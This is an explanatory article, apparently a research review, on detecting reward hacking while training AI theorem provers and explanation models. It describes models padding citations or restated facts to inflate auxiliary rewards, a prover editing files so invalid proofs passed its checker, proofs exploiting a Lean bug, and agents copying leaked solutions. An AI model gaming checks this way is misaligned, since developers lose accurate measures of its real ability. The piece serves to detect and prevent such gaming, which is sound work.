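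The video-editing model could lose its outcome reward by working too long. A prover could lose its reward this way only if its padding reached the token limit or Lean's time limit, so padding that stays within those limits won't necessarily lower the pass rate.

### Scoring the reasoning exactly

In all these experiments, the trusted measure covers only the end result, so when the process reward rises, nobody knows exactly how much of the rise reflects better steps. Arunkumar and colleagues designed a task in which a program can compute the quality of the reasoning itself.

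Their model explains the decisions of an access-control policy, a list of rules that allows or blocks a software agent's actions. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the presence of personal data. These features have only 124,416 combinations of values, so a program can check them all and find every minimal sufficient reason. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever values the others take, and that no longer does so if any feature is dropped.

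The model writes two to four sentences, and a program lists the features they cite. The exact checker then computes

- precision P: the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason
- recall R: the largest share of any one minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites
- score: 2PR / (P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision

If an explanation cites eight features and the full reason consists of three of them, precision is 0.375, recall is 1 and the score is 0.55.

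Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with groups of eight attempts. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on 96 held-out cases. Two runs trained on the exact score reached 0.838 and 0.905. In the other runs, the model trained on one of seven degraded checkers, and the exact checker scored every attempt without affecting the update, so these runs resemble the ones with no outcome reward.

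The degraded checkers imitate shortcuts that developers take:

- Outcome only: checks whether the explanation names the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- Sufficiency: checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision.
- Recall only: leaves out precision.
- Noise: gets each feature's cited status wrong with a fixed probability.
- Coarse categories: treats related features as the same.
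- Outdated policy: lacks one of the rules.
- Judge: uses a language model to identify the cited features.

### Four patterns

The results below cover every kind of checker and give two numbers where there were two runs. A step gives no signal if all eight attempts get the same reward. The next part explains selection error and mean gap.

| Checker used for training | Selection error | Mean gap | Steps with no signal | Final true score |
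|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

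Models padded their citations under the sufficiency and recall-only checkers. In the first sufficiency run, the final model scored 0.940 from the checker on the held-out cases, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. This happened because citing more features can never lower the checker's score. If three features settle a decision, those three plus any others also settle it. Restating facts is the same kind of padding under a reward that counts valid tactics.

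In the two sufficiency runs, the padded explanations got shorter, from an average of 65 words to 57 in one run and from 68 to 58 in the other, as the model packed more features into fewer words. Length gave early warning in the mathematics runs but would not have done so here, so a developer has to count whatever earns the auxiliary reward.

An overall score can also hide padding. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the padded model on five real access policies it had not seen. Its recall was 0.965, because it cited almost everything, and its precision of 0.702 was about the lowest of six models. Its combined score of 0.779 was still the highest of the six, though its lead was within the margin of error.

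Under the outcome-only checker, the reward saturated at 1.000 almost at once because nearly every explanation already named the right decision. In 137 of 150 steps, all eight attempts had the same reward, so the model learned nothing. The true score went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the noise. The model was hardly changing, even though a plot would appear to show divergence, with a perfect auxiliary reward above a flat true score. A prover's format reward would behave the same way if it were the only reward.

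Noise in the checker caused dilution. With a 15% error rate on each of ten features, the checker misreads at least one feature in about 80% of explanations. The true score ended at 0.821 with 5% noise, 0.678 with 15% and 0.641 with 30%. The checker's scores were lower than the true ones, so the reward understated the model's performance. A developer would look for the opposite gap, but noise of 15% or 30% did as much damage as padding.

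An earlier training recipe with 15% noise ended at 0.083. It used smaller groups, a higher learning rate and no limit on the size of updates. One run that trained on the exact score also collapsed under this recipe, so the optimizer can cause a collapse even when the reward is correct.

The remaining checkers were mostly harmless. By the end of training, the outdated policy scored explanations more than 0.3 below their true value, but it usually ranked them correctly, and the model trained with it performed about as well as those trained on the exact score. However, one of the two runs with coarse categories lost 0.065, slightly more than the 0.05 limit Arunkumar and colleagues had set for harmless checkers.

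### A test before training

Selection error is the probability that a checker prefers the worse of two texts. To measure it, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote six kinds of test explanation for each of 60 cases: an accurate one, half of an accurate one, one that cites every feature, a bare decision, a wrong decision, and one that cites only irrelevant features. They counted how often the degraded checker preferred the worse text across all pairs with different true scores, with a tie counting as half. A selection error of 0 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The test requires no training run. It measures ranking because, as Wahi points out, a constant error in the scores does no harm.

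The mean gap is the checker's score minus the true score, averaged over the test texts. Arunkumar and colleagues call a checker optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. The sufficiency checker is optimistic and the 15% noise checker is pessimistic, though their selection errors are almost the same. An optimistic checker that ranks badly gives high scores to some bad behaviour, and the model can move towards that behaviour. A pessimistic one mostly gives good behaviour too little credit, which weakens the training signal without leading the model towards a particular exploit.

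They summarize the relation as

damage ≈ β · s · u

Damage is how far the final true score falls below the average of the runs on the exact score. The selection error is s, and u is the share of steps that give a signal. The slope β is 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The paper therefore concludes that optimistic checkers do 2.3 times as much damage, and it recommends a pessimistic checker if one has to choose.

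That ratio is per unit of s · u, and the total damage differed much less between the two kinds of run. The two sufficiency runs lost 0.204 and 0.232, and the two runs with 15% noise lost 0.193 and 0.223. The sufficiency runs took similar damage from fewer updates, since 51 to 68 of their steps gave no signal. The formula was fitted to 13 runs after they had finished, and it predicts only about half the damage from the outcome-only checker.

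The language-model judge better illustrates the test's value. At the start of training, it gave explanations an average score of 0.884, against a true score of 0.731. Arunkumar and colleagues expected the model to exploit this overscoring. On the test texts, however, the judge had a selection error of only 0.090 and a slightly negative gap, and the model trained on it finished at 0.865. The test predicted this outcome correctly where comparing averages was misleading, although this was a single run.

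### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different training software. They varied the base model, the amount of supervised training, the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision.

As before, the sufficiency checker lowered the true score. It did so in all ten new comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven. Each run with this checker also cited more features than the matching exact-score run. Under the same conditions, the recall-only checker lowered the true score by 0.122, compared with 0.083 for the sufficiency checker. The outcome-only checker saturated again, and the outdated policy and coarse categories still did no harm.

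The size of the effect did not replicate. The drop caused by the sufficiency checker averaged 0.218 in the original runs but was between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations, including the number of trainable parameters and the precision of the weights, and none accounted for the difference. The new slopes for the damage formula were 0.565 and 0.175. Their ratio of 3.2 has an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so it supports little beyond the ordering of optimistic and pessimistic checkers.

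Dilution also did much less damage. In the two new runs with 15% noise, the losses were 0.018 and 0.012, within the margin of error, while the matching sufficiency runs lost 0.083 and 0.093. The replication is therefore stronger evidence for preferring pessimistic checkers than the original runs are.

Arunkumar and colleagues also conclude that gaming does harm only once a model is competent enough. The damage was 0.017 ± 0.039 with one base model and 0.087 ± 0.031 after longer supervised training. But the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the evidence for a threshold is weak.

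Training on 14 real access policies produced no usable measurement because the tasks were so easy that even the exact checker gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps. The positive results therefore come from one artificial task and models of at most 4 billion parameters.

### Applying the test to a prover

A prover developer can run a similar test with a theorem whose proof is known. Suppose the auxiliary reward is again the capped count of valid tactics, with ten or more scoring 1, and the known proof has twelve tactics. The share of the known proof that an attempt completes can serve as its true progress:

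| Test attempt | Auxiliary reward | True progress |
|---|---|---|
| First three tactics | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| First six tactics | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| First three tactics, then seven restated facts | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Whole proof | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Of the five pairs that differ in true progress, the reward ranks three correctly, puts the padded attempt above the six-tactic one, and ties the padded attempt with the whole proof. The selection error is 1.5/5 = 0.30 and the mean gap is +0.225, so by the reasoning above this reward encourages padding. The developer should use only beginnings of the known proof and padded versions of them, because a different valid route would appear to make no progress.

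Without the padded attempt, the selection error would be zero. The test detects only the kinds of gaming that its author thinks to include, and few people would have thought of an irrelevant exercise about perpendicular vectors. To rely less on foresight, a developer can run a short pilot and add the failed attempts with the highest auxiliary reward to the test set before the main run.

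## How can gaming be told apart from slow learning?

A falling verified pass rate is an obvious warning. But when the pass rate stays flat while the auxiliary reward rises, a developer can't tell from the two curves alone whether the prover is gaming the reward or slowly learning something useful. Both have happened in training runs outside formal proof.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The only reward was the score from a process reward model. That score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With a different process reward model, the score reached its maximum within 100 training steps, because the trained model had learned to answer every problem with a one-sentence promise to solve it step by step.

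In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles in which a program has to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Before training, the model solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. They first rewarded it for the share of test cases that its program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. They then continued from such a checkpoint and rewarded only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps fewer than 1% did so, and then the share rose sharply to nearly 100%.

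A developer who stopped to look after 100 steps would have seen much the same thing in both experiments.

### What can keep the pass rate flat

There are at least five explanations for a flat pass rate under a rising auxiliary reward:

- The prover is getting better at parts of proofs but cannot yet finish whole ones.
- The training theorems have become harder, which hides an improvement.
- The pass rate is rising, but there are too few successes to show it.
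- The prover has lost diversity, so it keeps making nearly the same attempt and never tries the approach that would work.
- The prover is gaming the reward.

Several of these can be true at once. A prover might pad its attempts at hard theorems while it improves on easier ones.

Lost diversity is a known side effect of GRPO, and *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) explains why. GRPO gives every correct attempt in a group the same advantage, so the correct solution the model writes most often gets the most reinforcement in total. In a toy problem with three correct answers, GRPO converged on one of them even when all three started out equally likely, while the overall share of correct answers stayed high. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) reports that a prover given 64 attempts per theorem instead of 32 proved no additional theorems. *Rewarding the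 Unlikely* (2025) made a prover's attempts more diverse by giving extra reward to correct proofs that the model was unlikely to generate.

An auxiliary reward could make failed attempts less varied in the same way, by reinforcing whichever unsuccessful approach earns the most partial credit. The prover would then write tidier failed attempts without finding any new proofs, and a developer might easily take this for gaming.

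### The case for patience

Success on whole proofs can lag far behind the skills they depend on. Suppose a proof has nine steps and the prover gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, so it finishes the proof with probability q⁹. Raising q from 30% to 50% is a large improvement, but it only raises the chance of a finished proof from 0.002% to 0.2%, which would appear as zero in most logs. Raising q from 70% to 90% takes the chance from 4% to 39%.

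*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyzes reinforcement learning on a mixture of short and long problems. It proves, under its assumptions, that if each level of difficulty is much harder than the last, the reward at the next level stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

Results on the textbook obligations in *ProofGap* are evidence that this gap is real. With eight attempts at each target, three provers with 7 or 8 billion parameters proved 32–35% of the 26,116 obligations but only 3–4% of the 3,015 complete theorems. On average, they proved over a quarter of the obligations for theorems they failed to prove and at least three quarters for theorems they proved.

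This is a reason not to treat every flat pass rate as gaming, but it doesn't show that training on local steps will eventually produce whole proofs. The figures compare different exercises at one moment, not one prover at different stages of training. An easy exercise tends to have easy steps and an easy theorem, so the two success rates would be correlated even if practice on steps didn't help the prover complete whole proofs.

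The obligations also come from the textbook's solutions, not from the provers' own failed proofs. A prover attempting one may assume everything the textbook has established up to that point. Someone else has already chosen which intermediate facts to prove, and that choice may be the hardest part of proving the theorem.

Comparisons between models in *ProofGap* support the same conclusion. On a subset of 280 obligations and the 280 theorems they came from, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each proved 87.86% of the obligations, but GPT-5.6-sol proved 60 theorems and Claude Opus 4.8 only 39. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model, proved 65% of the obligations and 9 theorems, while the specialized prover Goedel-V2-8B proved 39% of the obligations and 20 theorems. The limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt may have hurt the general-purpose models more on complete theorems. Proving individual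 steps and assembling them into a complete proof are evidently separable skills, and an auxiliary reward for valid steps mainly trains the first.

Even the puzzle experiments by Sun and colleagues give only limited support for waiting. When they used the same partial-credit reward on a harder family of puzzles, the reward again rose modestly and levelled off, but the share of complete solutions stayed at zero throughout. They also tried training the model on other kinds of puzzle first. Practice in matching patterns helped it master the original puzzles, which also involve patterns, but practice in comparing numbers, at about the same difficulty, did not.

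### How many attempts does it take to see a change?

Before looking for exotic explanations, a developer should check that the pass rate really is flat. Suppose it rises from 1% to 1.5%, a 50% improvement, and the developer samples 1,024 attempts at each of two checkpoints. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a difference as the square root of the two squared standard errors added together. If all the attempts are independent, this is

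√((0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 1,024) ≈ 0.0049

The true rise is 0.005, or about one standard error. A test with the usual 5% rate of false alarms would detect it only about 17% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the developer needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005² ≈ 7,700

attempts per checkpoint. Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% rate of false alarms and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. A flat line at zero is no more conclusive. If all 1,024 attempts fail, the true pass rate could still be about 0.3%.

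Since 7,700 attempts is only about eight training steps at 1,024 per step, it may seem that averaging a few neighbouring steps would solve the problem. But attempts at the same theorem tend to succeed or fail together, so they contain less information than the same number of independent attempts. For N theorems with K attempts at each, Miller gives the variance of the average as

(Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / N

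where x is a theorem's true pass rate and σ² is the variance of a single attempt at it. Suppose the prover proves 2% of theorems half the time and the rest never, which also gives a pass rate of 1%. Then Var(x) is 0.0049 and E[σ²] is 0.005. With eight attempts at each of 128 theorems, the standard error of the pass rate is 0.66 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for 1,024 independent attempts. The batch is worth only about 230 independent attempts.

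More attempts per theorem would barely help in this example, because most of the error comes from which theorems happen to be in the batch. Using the same theorems at both checkpoints helps a great deal, since their differences in difficulty largely cancel. If no theorem's pass rate has changed, the standard error of the difference is 0.93 percentage points with fresh theorems and 0.31 with the same ones. (*evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements both the correction for grouped attempts and the paired comparison.)

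A count of newly solved theorems is also misleading without a count of the theorems that the prover has stopped solving. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model repeatedly on the same 1,024 mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 64 attempts was correct. In one continuation from a shared checkpoint, an average of 120 problems went from unsolved to solved, while 116 went from solved to unsolved. Many of these problems probably switched by chance, since a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64.

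### Tests on attempts the developer already has

The easiest test is to split the credit between accepted and rejected proofs, as described earlier. Partial progress on unfinished proofs can't explain a rise in auxiliary reward that comes from accepted proofs, but a rise from rejected proofs could reflect partial progress, gaming, or both. When 99% of attempts fail, almost any rise will come from rejected proofs, so this second result is common and not very informative.

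The split is more useful on theorems that the prover already proves some of the time. If the prover is getting further through its proofs, it should start to finish more of them on these theorems first, and the increase is much easier to detect there. Detecting a rise in the pass rate from 30% to 45% takes only about 160 independent attempts per checkpoint. If credit for failed attempts rises on these theorems but the pass rate doesn't, partial progress becomes a poor explanation. The developer should choose the theorems using one set of attempts and measure the pass rate with another, because some theorems will qualify through luck that won't recur. A healthy result on these theorems doesn't rule out gaming on harder ones, because a prover could learn to pad mainly on theorems that look too hard for it.

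Counts of length, repetition, lemmas and trivial steps are also easy to compute. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried a reward for mathematics that depended partly on the share of steps that a process reward model marked as correct. The model learned to break simple calculations into tiny steps, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39. With another reward, which divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, the model packed entire solutions into a single step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports both behaviours in other trained models, with no gain in accuracy. Either a rise or a fall in step count can therefore be a sign of gaming.

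Repetition can reveal gaming too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that wrote critiques raised its process reward by repeating the same critique, while its outcome reward declined. Zhang and colleagues also saw repetition increase in the runs that lost accuracy.

A change in one of these counts is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't show that the prover is gaming the reward. Proofs also get longer when the theorems get harder or when the prover learns to state useful lemmas. A steady length doesn't rule out gaming either, since padding can replace useful text.

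A developer can measure the effect of padding more directly by removing it and rescoring the attempt. Tiwari and colleagues did something similar with wording. On problems from the 2025 AIME, training raised the average process reward from 0.246 to 0.641. When they had the trained model's solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. They attribute this drop of 0.169, or 43% of the total gain, to style. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but that doesn't show progress, because accuracy on the training problems was still close to zero.

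The equivalent test for a prover is to delete tactics that only restate known facts. Suppose the average credit for failed attempts has risen from 0.40 to 0.65, and deleting the restatements lowers the later figure to 0.45 without affecting the earlier one. Restatements would then account for four fifths of the rise. If the deletion changes neither figure, it rules out only padding that the deletion rule recognizes.

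Zhu and colleagues propose that failed attempts may contain a sign of real progress. They measured how undecided the model was at each token, then divided the average over the first fifth of an attempt by the average over the whole attempt. This ratio tended to be higher for failed attempts at problems the model soon solved than for those at problems that stayed unsolved. The experiment covered only ten training steps, on mathematics written in ordinary language, so a prover developer should test the ratio on past runs before relying on it.

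### Reading the suspicious attempts

Someone should also read the failed attempts with the highest auxiliary scores. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a training run in which coding agents copied solutions that the developers had accidentally left accessible. The agents did this in 12.33% of all attempts but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned reward. A person who read five random attempts would have had a 48% chance of seeing at least one case, compared with 94% for five random rewarded attempts.

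Reading attempts can reveal a trick that nobody thought to count. It is a poor guide to how common the trick is, because the reader has chosen the most suspicious attempts. Mixing in an equal number of high-scoring failures from an early checkpoint, and hiding which are which, helps keep the reader from finding only what they expect. The fixed-prover test described earlier is better than a reader's judgement when it is unclear whether a step is useful.

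Reading the attempts may also reveal a more ordinary cause, such as a limit on length or checking time. Kim and Yun trained with four time limits for Lean and got the worst results with 5 seconds, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer. A developer can check whether the time limit is the problem by rerunning Lean on the timed-out attempts with a longer limit.

Testing whether a length limit is the cause usually requires more training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a model learned to answer questions by searching for sources. Its training reward stood at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The developers doubled the maximum length, and accuracy collapsed again. They conclude that this proved the reward's structure was the cause. I think it only ruled out the length limit, but their explanation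 is a good one because the model habitually collected points for searching and citing.

### Tests that need more training

Training a second prover on the same theorems and with the same random seeds, but with only the 0-or-1 outcome reward, shows the overall effect of the auxiliary reward. Matching the seeds helps only at the start, because the two provers write different attempts as soon as their updates differ, so several pairs of runs are much better than one.

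If the pass rate ends up lower with the auxiliary reward than without it, the reward did harm, though not necessarily through gaming. It may have crowded out learning to write whole proofs, as the decomposition reward did in *Goedel-Code-Prover*. If the pass rate ends up higher, the reward helped on balance, even if the prover sometimes gamed it.

Comparing pass rates can be misleading when both are flat. In the puzzle experiment, training on complete solutions alone made no progress, and training on partial credit produced almost no complete solutions either. The pass rates at that point were nearly the same, but only the model trained on partial credit could go on to learn the task.

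A third run with a random auxiliary score can show whether the content of the reward matters. Rahman and colleagues trained a model with coin flips as the reward, and its accuracy stayed at about 30%, so they could rule out that any reward, even a random one, would have produced their gains.

The most informative test is usually to branch from a checkpoint where the pass rate has been flat for some time. The developer copies the model and optimizer state twice, then trains one copy with the auxiliary reward and the other without it. The copies have the same history, so any later difference comes from the reward or from chance. Chance can matter a good deal. When Zhu and colleagues compared two continuations that differed only in random sampling, one solved 12 of the 134 hard problems that the model had been failing and the other solved 8.3, averaged over three runs.

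If the pass rate rises only in the copy without the auxiliary reward, that reward had become an obstacle, though it may have helped earlier. The puzzle model improved rapidly after its partial credit ended, but it needed that credit to reach that point. If the pass rate falls only in the copy without the auxiliary reward, the reward was probably supporting some real ability.

The auxiliary score is worth recording in both copies, even where it no longer affects training. If it drops on theorems with some successes while the pass rate does not fall, the prover was being rewarded for something it didn't need. On theorems with no successes, the outcome reward gives no signal, so padding can persist long after the reward for it is removed.

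If both branches stay flat, the comparison can't distinguish gaming from slow learning. The puzzle model would have looked like a failure for about 450 steps after the switch, and developers can't use any test here to determine how long to wait.

### Reading the shape of the curves

The table applies these tests to the most common curve shapes. Its last row includes a problem with the pass rate itself, since a prover can find proofs that compile but aren't valid. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B did this.

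| Curve shape | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary reward rises, pass rate stays flat | Partial progress, harder theorems, too few attempts, lost diversity, gaming | Compare the same theorems with enough attempts, then use the fixed-prover test, then branch |
| Auxiliary reward rises, pass rate rises and then falls | Gaming, crowding out, unstable training | Branch without the auxiliary reward; unstable training will probably continue |
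| Both rise, but pass@k stays flat or falls | Lost diversity, caused by GRPO or by the auxiliary reward | Run with the outcome reward only |
| Auxiliary reward reaches its maximum, pass rate stays flat | A reward with no signal left, gaming, useful preparation for the full task | Read the top-scoring failures, then branch |
| Auxiliary reward stays flat, pass rate rises | Learning from the outcome reward, easier theorems | Compare the same theorems |
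| Both fall | Harder theorems, a length or time limit, unstable training | Compare the same theorems, then relax the limits |
| Both surge | A breakthrough, easier theorems, invalid proofs that pass the check | Compare the same theorems, then check the accepted proofs independently |

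## When does the checker's pass rate itself mislead?

If the checker begins to accept invalid proofs, the verified pass rate can rise along with the auxiliary reward, so the divergence stays small even if the prover is getting worse at proving theorems.

In the earlier illustration, A rose to 0.705, and the pass rate was 0.22 rather than the 0.354 expected from early training. If the checker also accepted 17% of the invalid attempts, the logged pass rate would be 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.17 = 0.353, and the shortfall would almost disappear. Splitting the rise in A between successes and failures wouldn't reveal the problem, because the accepted invalid proofs would be logged as successes.

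### What "verified" can mean

A pipeline may log a proof as verified when all it knows is that the file compiled. The developer wants to know something stronger, namely that the kernel accepted a proof of the original theorem from Lean's standard axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes checks of increasing strictness:

| Check | Problems it adds protection against |
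|---|---|
| Compile the file and look for errors and warnings | Failed tactics and missing steps in the theorem itself |
| List the axioms behind the proof | Missing steps in lemmas the proof relies on, and axioms that someone has added |
| Replay the stored proofs through the kernel (lean4checker) | Code that adds a theorem without a kernel check |
| Rebuild the proof in isolation and compare its theorem with a trusted copy (comparator) | Code that changes how Lean interprets the theorem |

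The second check works because Lean treats a missing step as an extra axiom. A complete proof should depend on at most the three standard axioms, propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound.

The manual suggests the last check only for high-risk cases such as prize competitions, but it also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones. That grouping seems right for a prover in training, which makes a thousand attempts per step and is rewarded for anything that passes.

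### A surge at step 80

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), by the LongCat team at the Chinese company Meituan, documents a checker fault in the training of a 560-billion-parameter prover. Around step 80, the share of training attempts that passed rose sharply. The team found that its pipeline checked only whether the file compiled and whether the target theorem's statement was intact. The prover could edit everything around that statement. It needed to make some of these edits, for example to add helper lemmas, but it had also learned to make edits that let invalid proofs pass.

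The team wrote a stricter check that analyses the structure of the whole file, added it to the reward, and resumed training from step 80. It then tested a faulty and a repaired checkpoint on 1,024 training theorems:

| Checks passed | Faulty model, step 100 | Repaired model, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| File compiles, statement intact | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Both, and the stricter check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

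The old pipeline accepted 999 of the faulty model's proofs, which put that model far ahead of the repaired one. The stricter check rejected 713 of them, leaving 286 that passed every check, against 499 for the repaired model. The paper gives no strict score for step 80, so the faulty model may have lost ability over the next 20 steps or just failed to gain any. The pipeline selected training theorems that the model solved only some of the time, so these results don't apply to other theorems.

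The team noticed the fault because the pass rate surged. A surge can also reflect real learning, as when the puzzle model of Sun and colleagues suddenly mastered its task, so a surge alone is a reason to recheck proofs but isn't evidence of a fault. A trick that spread slowly would have produced an ordinary-looking learning curve, and the team might have missed it.

Even after the repair, the stricter check rejected 203 (29%) of the repaired model's 702 proofs that passed the old checks, although such proofs had earned no reward since the restart. The model had probably learned the trick before step 80, and 16 steps may have been too few to unlearn it. Some of the rejected proofs may also have been valid, with harmless but unusual additions. Since the stricter check is now part of the reward, the prover may learn to get past it too.

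### The same problem in published results

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) trained two provers, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a reward of 1 for each verified proof. In a post to the Lean community's forum, *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) reported that at least three of the resulting proofs were invalid. One was for a miniF2F problem, and two were the smaller model's solutions to problems from PutnamBench, which collects university competition problems. A bug in Lean's front end, which processes a file before the kernel sees the proof, had suppressed the warning about a missing step, and the files compiled without the kernel ever checking the theorems.

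Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests the bug may explain why the smaller model beat the larger one on certain problems, a result that Ren and colleagues had attributed to a skill discovered through reinforcement learning.

Rute points out that even replaying the stored proofs would not have caught this by itself, because Lean had never stored the invalid theorems. Asking for a theorem's axioms would have worked, but only because Lean would have reported that the theorem didn't exist. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* found that in a later version of Lean, proofs of this kind appeared in the environment with the extra axiom that marks a missing step. An audit script should therefore reject a proof if its theorem is missing or depends on an unexpected axiom.

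That paper, from August 2026, argues that evaluations need kernel-level auditing. It listed the axioms behind every compiled proof from three provers on four benchmarks. The only invalid proofs came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench, which has 659 problems in the version used:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
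| Independent sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With independent sampling, making four times as many attempts raised the apparent number of solved problems by five, but the audited number by only one. The model was not trained between attempts. The extra attempts gave it more chances to produce an invalid proof that compiled, much as best-of-n sampling finds answers that a reward model overrates. The paper does not claim that tree search caused the larger number of invalid proofs.

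Faults like this are far from universal. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited 635 released miniF2F proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B and found no missing steps. Under a stricter standard, all 438 DeepSeek proofs still passed, but only 186 of the 197 Kimina proofs did. The other eleven used native evaluation, in which compiled code does a calculation and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. Those proofs may well be right, but they depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Two developers can therefore correctly report different pass rates for the same proofs, depending on whether they allow native evaluation.

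Checking a proof cannot establish whether the theorem was worth proving. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe benchmark theorems whose assumptions contradict each other, so any conclusion follows from them. The kernel correctly accepts a proof of such a theorem.

### Why equal rewards can favour invalid proofs

A wrongly accepted proof earns the same reward as a valid one, so it might seem that training should favour neither. Moya and colleagues work out when it favours the invalid one. If p is the share of attempts that the checker accepts and q is the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, the share of correct attempts is p(1 − q). Training pushes p up. Correctness falls at the same time if

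p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted attempts are wrong. The right side is the correctness gained because the checker accepts more attempts.

Two effects determine whether q grows. First, wrongly accepted answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share of all accepted answers, so training reinforces them more as they become more common. Second, depending on how the model generalizes, changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also make wrongly accepted answers more likely than correct ones, which speeds up the growth of q. The same changes may instead make wrongly accepted answers less likely than correct ones, in which case q can shrink.

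In their simplest example, a model chooses among three answers to one problem: a correct one, a wrong one that the checker accepts, and one that it rejects. The wrong answer gains on the correct one whenever it is already the more common of the two. Suppose the model starts by giving the correct answer 20% of the time and the wrongly accepted one 30% of the time. Solving their equations from that starting point gives:

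| Accepted | Correct | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 85% | 28% | 57% |
| 99% | 17% | 82% |

At first, both accepted answers become more common while the rejected one becomes rarer. Once few rejected attempts are left, the more common accepted answer can grow only by displacing the other. A developer who saw only the first column would think training was going well throughout. If the starting shares of the two accepted answers were swapped, the correct one would displace the incorrect one, so it matters how early the developer finds the fault.

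A real prover's answers to different theorems all depend on the same parameters, so the tipping point need not be at one half. Moya and colleagues also ran simulations with more complicated models. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness kept rising. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

In the next experiment, a language model with half a billion parameters had to rewrite a string of digits according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had those two right and the earlier digits wrong. The model began with supervised training on a mixture of 30% correct, 30% wrongly accepted and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Copying the hint is presumably easier than applying the rules,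 so this set-up probably favours the wrong answer more than most prover training would.

Moya and colleagues also tried a correction. They obtained the true verdict on some accepted answers and added a term to the update that made the wrong ones less likely. They adjusted this term so that it would not slow the rise in acceptance. With true verdicts on all accepted answers, 97.2% of the final answers were correct, compared with 95.2% with verdicts on a random quarter.

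### When the checker rejects valid proofs

The theory assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer. Lean checkers with a time limit do, so the full accounting is

true pass rate = accepted − wrongly accepted + wrongly rejected

where each term is a share of all attempts.

In Kim and Yun's time-limit experiment, a limit of 15 seconds gave the best overall balance and 5 seconds gave the worst results. Limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes beat 30, even though the longer limit wrongly rejects fewer proofs. Kim and Yun think that discarding slow proofs pushed the prover towards short, standard ones, which they suggest generalize better. That is plausible, but the advantage appeared only sometimes, so it could also be noise.

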